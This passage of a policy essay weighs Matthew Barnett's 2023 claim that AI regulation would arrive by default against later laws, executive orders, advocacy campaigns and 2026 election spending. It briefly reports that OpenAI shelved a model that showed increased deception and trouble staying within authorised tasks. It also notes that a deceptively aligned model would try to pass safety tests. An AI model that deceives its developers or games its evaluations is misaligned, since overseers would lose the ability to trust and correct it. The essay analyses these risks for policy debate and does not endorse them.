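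The FRONTIER Act is less promising. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the original bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Audits would help with SB 53's lack of verification. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a requirement to test for deception would have to come from how the regulator used its power to block models.

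Congress can be quick in the early stages. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the original FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill. The regulator would then have to choose its tests and would face the same technical problem as everyone else.

### What OpenAI did without a legal requirement

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

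This is better evidence for Barnett than anything in the two state laws. A leading developer looked for bad behaviour, found it and gave up a planned release, so the industry would struggle to argue that a legal duty to run such tests was unworkable. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond, and a competitor could decide differently. If the deception appeared only in tests designed to elicit it, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report it as an incident. The case is also weak evidence against Habryka, because OpenAI caught a model whose faults showed up under testing, and a deceptively aligned model would try to pass the tests.

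## Would regulation have come without campaigners?

Barnett's advice to put less effort into public advocacy depends on his claim that regulation would come by default. Events since 2023 suggest that governments would have regulated AI in some form anyway, but that campaigners did much to produce the rules on catastrophic risk.

Barnett's main evidence was timing. The AI risk community had warned for years, but governments acted only once language models became impressive. He therefore thought the models had prompted the response, "rather than any special push from EAs" (effective altruists). In the EA Forum comments, he added that he would expect governments to regulate a frightening new technology in any case, though not always thoughtfully.

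One commenter objected that the policies of 2023 did not "just happen", because people, many of them from the AI safety community, had put a huge amount of work into them. The commenter's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Barnett's: trying to govern AI might succeed, so the community should do more of what was working. Siebe Rozendal, another reader, argued that years of groundwork had made the idea of catastrophic AI risk credible, which allowed eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to read up on the arguments and speak openly about their concerns.

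Two of the events on Barnett's own list support the objection. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement on extinction. Both organisations belong to the community whose influence he was playing down. These documents made news in 2023, and would not have in 2018, because of language models, but someone still had to write them and find the signatories.

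### China and Europe as a test

The commenter who raised the objection suggested checking it by looking at places where the AI risk community had little influence. China had written rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by the end of 2022. In 2023 it added a regulation on generative AI that required developers to evaluate their training data and "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find harmful outputs. The commenter thought Chinese officials probably required this because testing is the common-sense way to stop a system misbehaving, though they might have taken the idea from Western safety researchers. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before concern about extinction was widespread.

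The commenter thought Biden's executive order was different, because its key provisions clearly reflected worries about existential risk. Without people pressing those worries, the administration would probably have produced something closer to its earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document about harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The commenter concluded that there was plenty of appetite for regulating AI even without concern about extinction, and that the important thing was to make the rules effective. Barnett replied that he had drawn exactly the same lesson.

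Barnett accepted the test too easily. It supports his claim that regulation comes by default, but he had also predicted that governments would adopt roughly the rules that safety researchers in the LessWrong community would write. Another reader pointed out that China's red-teaming standard defines misbehaviour quite differently from how those researchers would, and does not focus on catastrophe. Europe's case is also less clear, because the Commission's 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after the Future of Life Institute and others had lobbied for them. Campaigners can more plausibly claim credit for these duties than for any other part of the AI Act, and the duties are also what matters most in the Act for Barnett's forecast.

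China is a poor stand-in for a democracy without campaigners, since its government controls online speech for its own reasons. But a 2018 Chinese standards paper said that AI systems that might threaten humans must be regulated and assessed, and another in 2019 raised concerns about algorithms improving themselves. Officials can evidently develop some concern about catastrophe without a campaign, though that concern didn't determine what China regulated first.

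### Who was behind the later laws

Campaigners played a large part in California's SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, namely Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic supported it, while industry groups opposed it. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of "a multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety in the state".

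The order of events supports this account, although a sponsor has reason to exaggerate its own importance. According to a California State Senate press release, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the new bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. Experts shaped the new bill, much as Barnett would have wanted, but Newsom convened them only after campaigners had got a stronger one through the legislature.

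California might still have passed a law like SB 53 without campaigners, because the bill required little that leading developers had not already promised. Anthropic endorsed it while saying that it would prefer federal rules, and welcomed its reliance on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. A law that a large developer accepts doesn't need much campaigning to pass, though campaigners may still be needed to draft it.

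The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 is better evidence for Barnett. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order as largely about cybersecurity. Lohrmann (2026), in *The Mythos Race*, discusses it alongside Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The order's subject and timing suggest, but don't prove, that a new capability moved the administration, which had shown no wish to please safety campaigners. The safety community still had some influence, since Anthropic's founders were themselves worried about AI risk.

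The administration's response also stopped well short of binding rules. In September it announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. If this is roughly what an American government does without much pressure from safety campaigners, the default is a strong reaction to the danger but weak laws.

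### The money in the 2026 elections

Lobbyists would still have opposed regulation if there had been no safety campaigners. One reader warned in 2023 that more people would have to argue for regulation as its opponents organised. By 2026 the opponents had several super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* records $50 million from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. It had spent $23.3 million across 14 races by late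 October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into one of its own committees, which fights state AI bills, and was putting $65 million into two others.

The two main networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million on his June primary, most of it from Public First to support him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore removed an opponent without weakening the cause of AI safety.

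It did no better in November. Its largest bet on a competitive race, in South Carolina, failed after the Democratic candidate nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he spoke to thought the super PACs were avoiding such races because the public had turned against AI.

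Safety campaigners did not create most of that hostility. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post, counts over 800 community groups in 49 states organising against data centres, mainly over local grievances. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In this case a strong response did come by default, but it was not a response to the danger Barnett had in mind.

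Anthropic is part of the AI industry, so the election spending is hard to read as a contest between industry and campaigners. Molly White, the researcher who runs the tracker behind the Citation Needed figures, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to WYSU (2026). Some of the money supporting stronger regulation might have been spent even without a wider movement, because one company wanted different rules from another.

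### The comparison nobody can make

Records of sponsors and donations show who supported a law, but not whether it would have failed without that support. Nearly every law has sponsors. If Encode and its allies had never existed, another group might have taken up SB 53, or California might have passed it three years later. Bills that nobody proposed because nobody was campaigning for them also leave no record.

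The forecaster Eli Lifland raised this problem on LessWrong in 2023. He pointed out that Barnett's prediction market on deception concerned what would actually happen, not what would happen if people worried about existential risk stopped intervening. Barnett replied that a forecast of what would happen without their intervention would be almost worthless, since they would almost certainly intervene. That is a good reason not to bet on such a forecast, but Barnett's advice to those people still depended on one.

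### Good rules instead of public campaigns

Barnett said that if he was arguing against any one kind of work, it was public advocacy for AI safety, not careful work on the rules themselves. He was especially critical of a post that recommended slowing AI down with "stupid regulations", and of some pause proposals that had no way to adjust to new evidence.

He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties, as a warning. The law was meant to stop piracy, and it prohibited bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works even when nobody's copyright was infringed. Some critics argue that this rule discouraged cryptography research and so made computer systems less secure, while doing little about piracy.

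The example supports his demand for careful drafting better than it supports his case against public advocacy. Film and music companies lobbied hard for the 1998 law, and no mass movement forced it on Congress. Many well-informed insiders took part in the process that produced its flaws, and some of them had a great deal to gain.

Lifland asked what the advice would change in practice, since most people working on AI governance were already trying to make policy careful and well targeted. Barnett agreed and said he was arguing for their work. He also wanted the community to look for problems that would stay neglected. He suspected these would be ones people had barely thought about, because a danger that is hard to notice is unlikely to be solved by default.

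His own candidate was long-term value drift. In a 2023 comment he described a future in which AI systems take over nearly all work. People then retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles, and the systems' values change over the years until the systems stop following human wishes. No model has to deceive anyone for this to happen, so even perfect tests for deception would not prevent it. Lifland had no strong view, but thought it would be hard to find anything useful to do about the problem yet.

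He had two further objections to the advice. The first was that getting a rule earlier is valuable even if it was coming anyway, because governments then have more time to find its faults and improve it. The second was that rules much stronger than Biden's order might be necessary, and many in the community would have supported an international pause if it were politically possible. Newsom's opinion of SB 53 gives this some support, since Americans for Responsible Innovation quote him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

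Barnett replied that his claim was about the trajectory. Lifland doubted that the trajectory would continue without the community's help. He gave examples of what might reverse it, including a Republican president undoing much of Biden's order, which happened in 2025. That reversal makes it riskier to reduce advocacy on the assumption that the trend will continue without it.

People in the field were still arguing about this in 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the view of Anton Leicht, a commentator whose position is close to Barnett's. Leicht worries that a popular movement would adopt whatever causes attract the most support, such as bans on data centres, and drop existential risk. In his view, the community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could destroy both. Alex McCoy of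 the advocacy group Humans First shares Barnett's premise that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, but reaches the opposite conclusion. McCoy argues that organised groups will decide what the legislation contains, so a community that stays out of politics will have its concerns left out.

McCoy's argument shows a gap in Barnett's reasoning. Even if regulation is certain, advocacy isn't necessarily wasted, because it can affect what the regulation addresses. The Chinese rules and the data centre protests both suggest that other concerns easily displace catastrophic risk. Leicht could answer that a mass movement would displace it faster. A 2025 poll cited in the same article gives that answer some support, since existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI.

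### How Barnett's view changed

Barnett restated the claim in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he had started in 2020. He still expected a strong response by default, but now thought it would probably be too strong. He argued that societies usually overregulate technology, and found it difficult to name even one technology that was clearly underregulated. Pushing for more rules on AI would, in his view, move regulation further past the best level. He was therefore hesitant to push for more of it at all, though in 2023 he had asked people to improve regulation because it was coming.

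Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research as obvious counterexamples. He also thought AI was massively underregulated even if aligning it turned out to be easy. He gave about a 3% chance that somebody would build an AI that year that could make AI research ten times faster. He thought a foreign power that stole such a system would do great damage to American interests, and that this risk alone justified rules requiring very high security. Barnett replied by asking why Greenblatt thought the biological research needed more regulation, and did not address the security argument.

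Supporting the overregulation argument would require a survey of past technologies, and Barnett offered only his impression of them. The argument also depends on other views he gave in the same post: that aligning AI would probably be fairly easy, that no single system was likely to seize power by surprise, and that faster progress could save many lives. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than Barnett does will think the best level of regulation is higher, and may not expect actual regulation to exceed it.

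In 2025 Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents and hopes to eventually automate all work. He now has a commercial interest in light regulation, which is a reason to check his later arguments more carefully. It doesn't explain why his views changed, because he had published the main changes a year earlier.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the company's best-known reply to its critics, is an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that the book offers no real evidence that AI trained by current methods will have alien motives, and that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. This keeps Barnett's earlier assumption that AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn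 from its failures. But the essay credits OpenAI's repeated fixes for making language models safer and doesn't mention regulators, who did much to make cars and planes safer.

The essay does not revisit the 2023 prediction, and Barnett does not appear to have returned to it in 2026 either. He has qualified his remarks about value drift, though. In a later online exchange, he said the scenario was still his best guess at how AI could go wrong, but that he objected mainly to AI systems taking power by force. If people handed over power willingly, through law and trade, he thought the result would probably be good or at least morally neutral.
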